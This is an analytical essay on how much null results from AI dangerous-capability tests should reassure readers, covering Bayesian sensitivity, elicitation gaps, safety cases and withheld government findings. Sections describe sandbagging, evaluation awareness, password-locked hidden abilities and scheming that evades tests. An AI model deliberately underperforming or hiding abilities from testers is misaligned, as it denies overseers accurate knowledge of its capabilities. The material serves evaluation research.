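Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur's formula works for any method if the two harm rates are replaced with the method's chances of success against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. For a single trial, this is the same as the formula at the start of this section. If a team of experts would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, one failed attempt has a likelihood ratio of 0.11. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to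 match that at a worrying rate of 1 in 1,000. But the team's high success rate against unsafe models would be much less useful if it also succeeded 85% of the time against acceptable ones, because a failed attempt would then have a ratio of only 0.67.

To estimate a test's sensitivity, testers need to run it on a model known to have the ability, which Kaur calls a positive control. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never report how often the test detected them. The Kimi K3 test had something similar, since other models did exploit the Chrome flaws that Kimi K3 failed to exploit. The 16 longest Cybench challenges had no comparable control in 2024. Human teams had solved them all, so they were possible, but there was not yet evidence from any model that the institute's agent software would let a capable one succeed.

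The evidence needed to approve a release depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kaur's rule compares the harm of releasing a dangerous model with the harm of delaying a harmless one. An official who thinks the first is 100 times worse should approve a release only if the odds of danger are below 1 to 100, or just under 1%. If the starting estimate is 10%, a null result from a test with 90% sensitivity lowers it to 1.2%, which is still slightly too high.

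### Are the trials independent?

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, meaning that once the true rate is known, the outcome of one trial gives no information about the next. This assumption is roughly right for a varied list of prompts, although Kaur warns that many lists contain groups of near-copies. It does not hold for repeated attempts at agent tasks.

The American institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 Cybench challenges, and the model succeeded in about 35% of attempts. It failed all ten attempts on 22 challenges, succeeded in all ten on 13, and had mixed results on the other five. If every attempt had had the same independent 35% chance of success, o1 would have failed all ten on about one challenge in 75.

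Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. For o1's results, ρ is about 0.9 and the design effect about 9, so the 400 attempts contain about as much information as 44 independent ones. Retrying a challenge shows whether a failure was bad luck, but it tells us little about other challenges. US AISI and UK AISI avoided the worst error by calculating their standard errors from the number of tasks rather than attempts.

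The tasks aren't fully independent either. Nearly all the British tasks on operating systems also required skills from other fields of hacking, so a model that lacked one skill could fail several tasks for the same reason. A fault in shared software could also lower many scores at once. During the Sonnet test, the British institute found that its Python tool was timing out and that the agent was mishandling the name of the target machine. Performance improved when it fixed these faults. If it had missed them, adding more tasks would not have helped. The ranges given above for 14 tasks or 16 challenges are therefore too narrow.

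This problem is worse in expert red teaming. If an expert sends 100 prompts, choosing each in light of the last answer, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial needs a fresh start, with a different person or at least no shared information. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting each prompt as a separate trial.

Whether tests are independent also matters when a reader combines their results. Two null results from independent tests, each with 50% sensitivity, would lower a 10% estimate to 3%. If both tests miss the same cases, the second adds no information and the estimate stays at 5.5%.

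For reasons like these, some reviewers prefer not to use numbers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The argument relied on tests in which the model had done poorly at acting unnoticed and at understanding its own situation. The reviewers asked the Bayesian question of whether these results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They did not publish likelihood ratios because they thought the inputs were too subjective, the pieces of evidence were too dependent on each other, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing.

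They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, and only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. That caution is reasonable, but "moderate" and "weak" are still judgements about a likelihood ratio. A reader making a decision needs at least a rough number, and can try several values for the tests' sensitivity to see whether the decision changes.

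### From capability to harm

A model's capability is only one of the factors that determine how likely harm is. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the AI governance nonprofit GovAI, offers a way to include the others in a risk estimate.

Righetti considers one specific harm: an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people because a "lone wolf", meaning one to five people with no state or terrorist organisation directing them, made and released a virus. The estimate is a product of six numbers:

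- how many people have the relevant education and enough money
- what share of them could make a known virus in a laboratory
- what share of those could also obtain the materials and avoid detection
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely a released virus is to cause an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti estimated each number from case studies, surveys and interviews, then changed some of them to represent a future in which AI gives substantial help. In that scenario, a controlled trial finds that AI lets an additional 10% of science graduates make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. AI also helps such graduates write attack plans that an expert panel rates as satisfactory. Righetti assumed no new safeguards.

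| | Baseline | With substantial help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that a released virus causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of such an epidemic in a year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| 90% range for that probability | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 12.75% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Righetti assumes that biologists with PhDs are more likely to attempt an attack, so they account for much of the baseline risk, and AI helps them less than it helps beginners.

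Suppose a reader thinks a new model has a 10% chance of providing this much help, and that no public model already does. From these figures, the yearly probability of a lone-wolf epidemic is about 0.24%. By Bayes' rule, a null result lowers it to 0.20% if the test has 50% sensitivity and to 0.16% if it has 90%. No result for this model could bring it below 0.15%, because that much risk exists without the model.

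These changes look small in percentages but are large in expected deaths. Substantial help from AI would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, so a 10% chance of it represents 1,200. A null result from a test with 50% sensitivity lowers that estimate by almost half, to about 660, and the remaining risk could still justify expensive precautions.

Other bottlenecks limit how much any single ability matters. When Righetti raised only the laboratory success rate of science graduates, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. Raising only the share of these graduates who would try an attack, to one in a million, left expected deaths below 33,000 a year. Raising both took them above 100,000. A null result on laboratory skills should therefore move a risk estimate further if many people want to attempt an attack, but no test of a model measures how many do.

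Intent is also one of the hardest numbers to estimate. Such attacks are rare, so there is little data, and Righetti notes that terrorists' choice of weapon can change quickly with events and publicity. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, close to Righetti's. But they had seen Righetti's figures first, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would have been. For some of the six numbers, individual reviewers gave ranges that did not overlap. The model also leaves out states, larger groups and non-contagious agents such as anthrax, so it covers only part of the biological risk.

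A reader cannot use the 2024 biology scores directly in this calculation, because Righetti's thresholds depend on what people achieve with a model's help. The reader would first have to guess, from a model's score on questions about DNA sequences, how likely a beginner is to succeed in a laboratory with the model's help.

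## How much capability could the testers have missed?

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it an unhelpful prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. The wider the gap between what a model does in testing and what it can do, called the elicitation gap, the more likely the test is to miss a dangerous capability, and the less a null result should reassure anyone.

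### Signs of a gap in the joint tests

In both 2024 tests, the institutes ran the models in a simple loop. Their software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had tried so far. The model replied with a command, the software ran it and added the output to the record, and the loop repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of messages. US AISI and UK AISI reported that the British team tried only one agent design on its hacking tasks and did not tailor it to any of them, although some other existing designs might have worked better.

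To find faults, the testers first ran each test on practice tasks, read the results and adjusted the prompts and software before running the full set. With o1, some problems remained, so the testers went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again. This was meant to make faults rarer, but US AISI and UK AISI did not report that it eliminated them.

Some failures had little to do with hacking ability. In the Sonnet test, the agent sometimes found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. The British testers spotted these cases by hand and counted them as successes, but automatic scoring alone would have counted them as failures.

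The British testers also kept their prompts short so that the tasks would stay difficult. A typical prompt gave the address where the flag was hidden and asked whether the model could find it. Human competitors in the public challenges may have had fuller instructions, and a real attacker would make the prompt as long as was useful.

More time seems to help some models more than others. When the American institute halved the limit on Cybench from 100 messages to 50, Sonnet's success rate fell by less than 1%, so raising the limit to 200 would probably have added little. But o1 kept solving new challenges at message counts where the other models had levelled off, so its score of 45% is more likely to be an underestimate. The institutes also kept their spending low, whereas an attacker with a valuable target has no reason to stop at 100 messages.

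The biology tests give the clearest example of testers finding capability they would otherwise have missed. With standard software packages, Sonnet went from scoring well below experts on DNA and protein questions to scoring slightly above them. The American institute called its similar set-up for o1 "fairly basic" and thought web search, access to research papers and tools designed for the questions could raise scores further.

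Nearly all these scores also come from models working alone, but an attacker would work with the model. The main exception was when the British team tried to help Sonnet with three hacking tasks, and it still failed all three.

### The same model, tested twice

Because the upgraded Sonnet became a reference model for o1, the institutes tested it again about a month later. The results changed.

| Test of the upgraded Sonnet | First report | Second report |
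|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking, ten attempts (UK) | 36% (5 of 14) | 46% (6 of 13) |
| Cybench, ten attempts (US) | 32.5% (13 of 40) | 35% (14 of 40) |
| Cybench, single attempt (US) | 26.5% | 29.8% |
| MLAgentBench, average score (US) | 57% | 49% at most |

Each of the two increases in the ten-attempt scores comes from one more solved task, which chance could easily explain. A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. The model may also have changed slightly between the tests, since the first used a pre-release version and the second used the public one.

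The MLAgentBench score fell, perhaps because the American institute changed the rules between the tests. It raised the message limit from 60 to 100 but also capped the time an agent could spend running tools at two hours per attempt.

The older version of Sonnet gives clearer evidence because both tests used the same version, which had been public since June 2024. In the first report, it failed three British hacking tasks called "my first pwnie", "XXS Attack" and "SQL Injection 3". It solved all three in the second report, so it must already have had some ability to solve them when it failed. It solved "my first pwnie" in only one of ten attempts, which suggests luck. Changes to the agent software may explain the other two successes, but neither report gives a cause.

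These comparisons show that a fixed model's score can change by a task or more when the same testers repeat a test with similar methods, but they don't show what a team with quite different methods would have found.

### What better software can do

A case from earlier in 2024 shows how large the difference can be. Meta had published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting "buffer overflows", which are flaws that let a program write more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, so the excess overwrites adjacent memory. The models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that the models were unlikely to disrupt hacking in their present state.

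Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model was given a program's full source code and had to provide the input that would trigger the flaw in a single answer. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss. Their own software, Project Naptime, let models browse the code, run Python scripts and inspect the running program in a debugger. Models could take up to 16 steps per attempt, and the software automatically checked whether the attempt had worked.

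GPT-4 Turbo's average score on the buffer overflow tests rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 0.71 with one attempt and a perfect 1.00 with ten. The table shows Glazunov and Brand's results for all four models they tested, including their own runs with Meta's original prompt.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
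| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Extra attempts explain little of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement. With the original prompt, 20 attempts raised its score only to 0.20, all from partly correct answers. The software barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which apparently lacked the skill to use it. Gemini 1.5 Flash looked similarly weak until Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to its prompt, telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it. Its score after 20 attempts then rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

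The gain was much smaller on another class of tasks, in which the model had to make a program crash. GPT-4 Turbo first scored 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts, but many of the programs had an unintended shortcut. Without the shortcut, it scored 0.55, compared with 0.32 using the original prompt with the same number of attempts and the same crash detector.

The joint tests did most of what Naptime did. They let models reason at length, use tools, see the results of their commands and try ten times. A jump as large as GPT-4 Turbo's is therefore unlikely for Sonnet or o1, though a smaller one is quite possible. Sonnet failed even with hints and partly written code, so the testers are more likely to have missed some apprentice-level ability than expert-level ability.

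Higher scores may also overstate the practical threat. Every challenge in Meta's tests contained a flaw, whereas real researchers spend much of their time working out where to look. Glazunov and Brand thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they would matter in daily security work. Meta's researchers may have been right about the practical threat in 2024, even though their results badly understated how well GPT-4 Turbo could do on the tests.

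The UK's AI Security Institute now researches elicitation itself. According to the institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research suggests that elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with five to 20 times more computing power. The institute's list of methods includes better prompts, tools and choosing the best of several answers. The 2024 testers used all of these to some extent, so they had gained part of that benefit. The list also includes having several copies of a model criticise each other's work, which the simple loop in the joint tests did not do.

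### Can a failed test set an upper limit?

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests of this kind cannot set an upper bound on a model's capability. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI. A success proves that a model can do at least that much, but a failure doesn't rule out that it could do more, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have found the best prompt, agent software or further training. Their main example is Naptime.

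Models can learn from what is in their prompt. A model that has most of the skills for an attack might learn the missing one from a user's instructions. A model that narrowly fails every part of the attack might also improve enough from such instructions to complete all of it.

This argument is right if an upper bound means proof. But Barnett and Thiergart also write that tests do not provide strong evidence that a capability is absent, which is true only of tests with low or unknown sensitivity. A null result can be strong evidence if the testers have shown that their methods usually find the ability in models that have it. A model's failure despite help is also evidence that it lacks the ability. The British testers gave Sonnet the correct strategy for an attack, and it still could not write the program, so they had already tried a version of what Barnett and Thiergart worry about. Someone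 might still find a better hint, but that is less likely than it was before the testers tried.

METR, a tester outside government, was similarly cautious about o1-preview, one of the reference models in the joint tests. The model did no better on METR's own tasks in autonomy and AI research than the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR could not confidently put an upper bound on o1-preview's abilities. If that upper limit was unknown, the o1 report's finding that o1 was about level with o1-preview left o1's limit unknown too.

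METR (2025) thought a later OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, was unlikely to pose large risks, based mainly on METR's general understanding of what current models could do. The test results were consistent with that view, but METR did not believe they were enough by themselves to rule out large-scale risks. In terms of Bayes' rule, most of METR's reassurance came from its starting estimate.

### Do testers only need to outdo attackers?

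The argument about upper bounds is weaker for misuse, because an ability that nobody can get out of a model cannot help a criminal. Testers only need to find at least as much as the people who might misuse the model, not everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle.

Testers may have advantages over attackers. A developer can give them a version of the model without safety training, or let them train it further on the dangerous task. A well-equipped team should usually draw more capability out of the model than an amateur with an ordinary account.

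The 2024 tests were weaker than that. The institutes had limited time with the models before release, while the public would have much longer. According to both technical reports, users would probably discover techniques that improved the models' performance. Most of those users mean no harm, but criminals can copy the techniques they publish.

States are much harder for testers to outdo because they have money and specialists. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that states may also hold private collections of software flaws that would make better training material than anything the testers have. Information about what the most capable states can do is classified, so testers may not know what they have to outdo.

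It is less clear that such states would want the model. If it is worse at hacking than their own staff, they may find it easier to do the work themselves. Barnett and Thiergart think this changes once a model exceeds human ability or makes attacks much cheaper, and a model below human level could be enough if it allowed automation on a new scale. So testers can reasonably argue that a weak model adds little to what a state can do, but they should base this on a comparison with the state's own hackers, not on having tried harder than the state would.

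The reply fails most clearly when anyone can download the weights. Attackers then have roughly the same access as the testers, and they can spend years removing the safety training, training the model further and trying new agent software. The developer cannot withdraw the model, because copies will remain in circulation. Kimi K3's failures on the Chrome flaws are good evidence about what it could do in July 2026, but weaker evidence about what the same weights could do after a year of further training.

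A thief who steals the weights of a closed model gains the same freedom. Barnett and Thiergart reported in 2024 that experts thought determined states could already steal weights. So a null result that depends on testers having better access than attackers also depends on the company keeping the weights secure.

None of this helps with loss of control, because a system acting against its operators' wishes would not need a human to draw out its abilities and might use ones that testers never discovered.

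### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which is called sandbagging. For example, it might get hacking tasks wrong so that its developer will not add restrictions. To do this only on tests, the model needs some ability to tell a test from ordinary use, called evaluation awareness. Test tasks are often easy to recognise, since few real users ask a model to find a secret string on an otherwise empty network.

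Sandbagging would be harder to correct than the faults in o1's tool use. Ordinary faults tend to affect harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones, and better software reduces them. A sandbagging model could do well on harmless tasks and deliberately fail the dangerous ones, no matter how many attempts it had. The test would then be least likely to detect dangerous capabilities in the models that most need testing. It would be a warning sign if a model did much worse at hacking than at ordinary programming of similar difficulty, because a model's skills usually rise and fall together.

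Goemans and colleagues judged in 2024 that the leading models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding abilities from testers. Sandbagging is therefore a poor explanation for the modest results of Sonnet and o1, but the judgement does not apply to much more capable models. The researchers also considered sandbagging less relevant to misuse, presumably because a model that hides an ability from testers may also hide it from criminals.

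A model might also sandbag on the tests meant to detect sandbagging. Google DeepMind based its argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme partly on the model's low scores in tests of acting unnoticed and understanding its own situation, but a model that was good at both might choose to fail those tests. Some researchers use "honeypots", situations in which a model could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. Harmful behaviour in a honeypot is evidence of danger, but a model that behaves well may be harmless or may have recognised the test.

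### What would justify a claim of inability?

Other industries, including aviation and nuclear energy, use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues, who work at GovAI and the UK institute, wrote a template for arguing that an AI model is not capable enough to add unacceptable risk from hacking. A developer using it would take these steps:

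1. Describe the attackers, methods and targets of concern, starting with the easiest route to harm. An example is a model that helps a technical non-expert find flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice could.
2. Choose test tasks that stand in for the attack, and show that success at them predicts success in reality.
3. Decide what score would be too high, ideally by measuring how people at each skill level do on the same tasks.
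4. Run the tests in the ways an attacker might use the model, such as chatting with it or building an agent.
5. Show that the testers drew out as much ability as that attacker could, and that the model was not sandbagging.

This covers only familiar kinds of attack. Testers cannot design tasks in advance for new kinds, so the developer has to watch for them after release and be ready to take the model offline.

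The first step assumes that a model that can't do easy tasks probably can't do harder ones. This is usually a sensible assumption, but it doesn't always hold for AI models because their skills are uneven. In the American test, o1 never solved a cryptography challenge that the fastest human team solved in 29 minutes, but it did solve six challenges that took human teams longer.

The effort needed for the fifth step depends on the attacker. For the most sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving prompts, tools and training on practice tasks until they see no more failures caused by the set-up and further work brings little gain. The testers should document what they tried and give independent reviewers the transcripts. They should also follow public leaderboards, in case someone else has found a better method.

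One of the most useful checks is fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of the task done well. If the model's score then rises sharply, the earlier test may have missed an ability that little training was needed to bring out. Fine-tuning also makes sandbagging harder, because it pushes the model towards correct answers. According to Goemans and colleagues, a scheming model could not get round fine-tuning without a sudden and significant jump in capabilities.

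But a model that still fails after fine-tuning may have had poor examples to learn from, or may have learned them without being able to apply them to new tasks. Barnett and Thiergart add that fine-tuning does not work as a test for abilities beyond those of humans. For instance, nobody can write training examples of a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

The 2024 tests were not safety cases, and the institutes never claimed they were. Under the template, showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability would require much more evidence than the tests provided.

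| What the template asks for | What the 2024 hacking tests had |
|---|---|
| Tasks that predict success in a real attack | Challenges graded by skill, with "no guarantee" that they reflected realistic work |
| Scores of people at each skill level | Expert ratings, plus results from human competitions for some tasks |
| Elicitation until further work brings little gain | One agent design, adjusted on practice tasks in the time available |
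| Fine-tuning | None in the published account of the method |
| Independent review of transcripts | For o1 on Cybench, review by experts from the US institute and two other American agencies |

The missing human scores matter most for a claim like the example in the first step. Working alone, Sonnet solved between a third and a half of the apprentice-level tasks. Nobody can say whether it could raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice without knowing how many of those tasks people at each level would solve.

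Goemans and colleagues list ways in which even a complete safety case could fail. Testers may feel commercial pressure to choose tasks that the model does badly on, and people who discover better elicitation methods may keep them secret. Setting the danger threshold well below the level of real concern partly addresses the second problem, because a moderate improvement after the test would then not make the model dangerous. The template also treats each claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions attach probabilities to the claims, which would make a safety case much easier to turn into a risk estimate.

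Testers can estimate a test's sensitivity by planting an ability in a model and checking whether the test finds it, which is the kind of positive control Kaur describes. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers did this by training language models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password. They then tried to recover the ability with various elicitation methods.

A government institute could do the same before testing a new model. Suppose its testers recovered a planted hacking ability in nine models out of ten. With so few models, their true success rate could plausibly be between about 60% and 98%. If they had put the chance that the new model has such an ability at 10%, and their false-alarm rate was 5%, a null result would lower that estimate to between 0.2% and 4.5%. Testing more models would narrow the range. A harder problem is that an ability researchers have locked behind a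 password may be easier or harder to recover than one a model hides on its own.

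## What can outsiders infer when findings are withheld?

Some test results never reach the public, such as the UK institute's biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. MLex pointed out that the Sonnet biology findings were missing on the day the model's other results came out.

Outsiders might conclude that the UK institute found something frightening, or that it keeps all such findings private, whatever they are. Which conclusion is closer to the truth depends mostly on how the institute decides what to publish.

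### What the UK institute has published since

In December 2025 the institute released its Frontier AI Trends Report. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as the institute's first public overview, based on two years of testing. The report fills part of the gap left by withheld findings, but its passages on biology and chemistry do not identify which model got which result.

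On UK AISI's own biology questions, people with PhDs or similar experience score around 40%. In 2024, the institute first tested a model that beat them, and by late 2025 the leading models were far ahead. Experts average 48% on the chemistry questions, where models were catching up fast. The institute also tests whether models can write laboratory protocols and fix failed experiments, since knowledge alone doesn't make a model as useful as a trained colleague. It dates the first accurate protocols to late 2024.

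The most worrying results come from studies of people using models. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. Novices with a model could also succeed at hard laboratory tasks in the institute's internal studies. These results are evidence of uplift, which neither of the 2024 reports measured.

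The institutes tested Sonnet and o1 in the autumn and winter of 2024, which fits the dates for both the first model to beat the experts and the first accurate protocols, but the UK institute could have reached either milestone with another model. A reasonable guess is that at least one of the two models scored near expert level on the British questions, because the American institute had already found that both could match experts on some tasks. Such a score would not have been very alarming, unlike a fivefold uplift. The Trends Report covers models released up to October 2025 and does not link the fivefold uplift to Sonnet or o1.

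The later report shows that the institute was willing to publish worrying biology results once it left out the models' names. So in 2024 it may have objected mainly to linking such results to a specific product that anyone could use.

### What readers can learn from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why silence can be revealing. Suppose ten developers have models with danger levels from 1 to 10. Each knows its own level, can prove it at no cost, and wants the public to think its model is safe. If they all stay silent, the public assumes each model is at the average, 5.5. Developers at levels 1 to 5 would look safer if they published their levels, so they do. The average among the silent ones is now 8, so levels 6 and 7 publish too. This continues until only the developer at level 10 has nothing to gain from publishing, and the public correctly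 assumes the worst about anyone who stays silent.

The argument works quite well for a company that withholds a test result it could publish. It works less well for a government institute, which has no product to sell and may have security reasons to keep even a harmless result private. It also fails if the public does not know whether a result exists, because those who stay silent about bad news can then be mistaken for those with no news, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985. That was not possible for the UK institute in 2024, since both reports said it had run biology tests.

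A reader can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a withheld finding should change an estimate. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a biology test produced an alarming finding, for example that a model could guide a beginner through making a virus. Suppose also that the testers withhold 80% of alarming findings and 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such tests, 100 would produce alarming findings, of which the testers would withhold 80, and 900 would produce harmless findings, of which they would withhold 90. Of the 170 withheld findings, 80 would be alarming, so learning that a finding was withheld should raise the reader's estimate from 10% to 47%.

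Other policies give very different answers.

| What the testers do | Alarming findings withheld | Harmless findings withheld | A 10% estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold mainly bad news | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Withhold bad news slightly more often | 60% | 40% | 14% |
| Withhold everything in the field | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Publish mainly warnings | 20% | 60% | 4% |

If testers withhold all their findings in a field, outsiders can't infer from their silence whether they found a dangerous capability. An institute that wants to keep dangerous findings secret has to withhold harmless ones too, because otherwise outsiders would know that it had found something dangerous whenever it didn't publish. So even an institute that had found nothing dangerous in Sonnet would have had a reason not to publish.

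Readers usually do not know the institute's policy, but silence is also evidence about what the policy is. A reader might think it equally likely that the institute withholds everything and that it withholds mainly bad news, as in the top row of the table. An institute that withholds everything is always silent, while a selective one is silent 17% of the time. After one silence, this reader should put the chance of a blanket policy at 85% and the chance of an alarming finding at 15%.

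The findings on o1 were also withheld, which makes a blanket policy even more likely. If the findings on the two models were independent, the reader's estimate for each would fall back to 11%. They probably were not, since o1 came out only six weeks after Sonnet and a tester alarmed by one might well have been alarmed by the other. On these assumptions the estimate lies between 11% and 15%, so the missing British findings justify only slightly more worry about biology.

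Outsiders can also draw inferences from what companies did after seeing the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI both released their models after seeing the findings of US AISI and UK AISI. If a company would release a model 95% of the time after a harmless finding and 60% of the time after an alarming one, its decision to release lowers the estimated chance of an alarming finding from 10% to 6.6%. The effect is small because companies have strong commercial reasons to release their models, and neither institute could stop them.

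### How publication narrowed in 2026

The 2024 reports had gaps but were otherwise detailed. In 2026 the US government began to withhold much more. On 9 June, a week after the executive order that set up classified testing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the US institute to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. The institute would continue to test models and share its findings within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, which cited unnamed sources.

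The pause had at least one exception. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, the Chinese model that failed to exploit the Chrome flaws. The report also gave scores for leading American models. If the US institute publishes reports only on foreign models, its silence about an American model is weak evidence about that model, and the public gets a skewed picture of which models are dangerous.

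The institute had stopped publishing its research by November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The institute had no permanent leader, and its annual budget was $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

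The White House has also kept the rules of the new testing system secret. It announced on 3 August that its voluntary framework was final, but Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start using it. The next day officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry fears that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

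Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued the government for the documents on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In its reply of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total, including the seven-page framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

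Although the government refused to release the records, it had to supply an index describing each one. Of the 30 records, 28 were messages to AI companies about which "trusted partners" could use a "covered model" before its release. Under the executive order, a covered model is one that meets the secret threshold for hacking ability. If the index uses the term in the same sense, outsiders can infer that officials have decided at least one model meets the threshold, but they don't know which model or how far above the threshold it was.

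Access became a problem too. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. The UK institute was allowed to test the previous version, Mythos 5, although Anthropic had also restricted that version to selected American organisations (Ticong, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

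The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But for some weeks, a reader who found no British report on a new American model could not tell whether the institute had found nothing, found something and withheld it, or never received the model. This is the situation Dye described, and the missing report should not count as evidence in either direction.

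### The security case for secrecy

There are good reasons to withhold some findings. Criminals would learn which model to use from a report that a particular model gives useful help with pathogens. The same report on Sonnet showed that testers could routinely get round its safeguards in 2024, so if the UK institute had found something alarming about the model's biology skills, publishing it alongside that result would have been reckless.

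Secrecy can also make tests better. Developers may train their models on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the scores then overstate what the models can do on other tasks. A developer that knew the exact threshold for a covered model might try to stay just below it. Agencies with classified knowledge of foreign hackers can design more realistic tests than a public body, but only if they keep the details secret.

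A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, a few weeks' head start gives defenders time to fix them.

These arguments are much stronger reasons for withholding details or delaying publication than for never disclosing the overall result. A tester can report that a model crossed a threshold without listing the tasks it solved. The UK institute's Trends Report gave the public a fairly clear account of biological capabilities without naming the models. Senator Ted Budd took a similar position in a letter of 26 June 2026 to Cairncross and another White House official. He supported the administration's security aims and the National Security Agency's role, but asked it to let the US institute publish its research "to the extent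 possible".

### What secrecy costs

When testers publish in detail, outsiders can find their mistakes, such as the conflicting hacking scores in the o1 report. A secret report may contain equally bad errors, but far fewer people can notice them. The Federation of American Scientists similarly objects that, in the classified system, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the process can check either decision.

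Officials also have their own motives. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for Protect Democracy, a party to the lawsuit, argues that the administration has a record of using its powers to reward some companies and punish others, so the public should not assume it is acting in good faith. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that the White House could alter or mute the institute's findings to please the industry. Others told the news agency that being closer to the president might bring the institute more money and influence.

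Withholding results can make an announcement less reassuring even if readers only suspect that officials are hiding something. A null result from the test with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate lowers a 10% estimate to 1.2%. Now suppose officials keep the results secret and announce only whether they have concerns, and the reader suspects that they would announce "no concerns" after half of all positive results. That announcement lowers the estimate only to 5.9%, which is slightly less reassuring than an openly published null result from a test that misses half of all dangerous models.

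This loss also affects people who have to act on the results. A hospital deciding how urgently to improve its network security, or a foreign government deciding whether to match American precautions, has little reason to rely on a reassurance it cannot check. Companies seem to value a credible public tester. OpenAI, for example, called for a stronger US institute shortly before the reported pause.

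### Partial remedies

Testers could publish their methods and keep the results secret. They might disclose how many tasks they used, how long they spent on elicitation, and how often their methods recovered an ability planted in another model, without revealing any dangerous questions. Outsiders could then estimate the test's sensitivity and work out how much to lower their risk estimates if officials announced a null result. But methods alone are no evidence about a particular model, so a reader who knew everything about the UK institute's biology tests except the results would still have an estimate of 10%.

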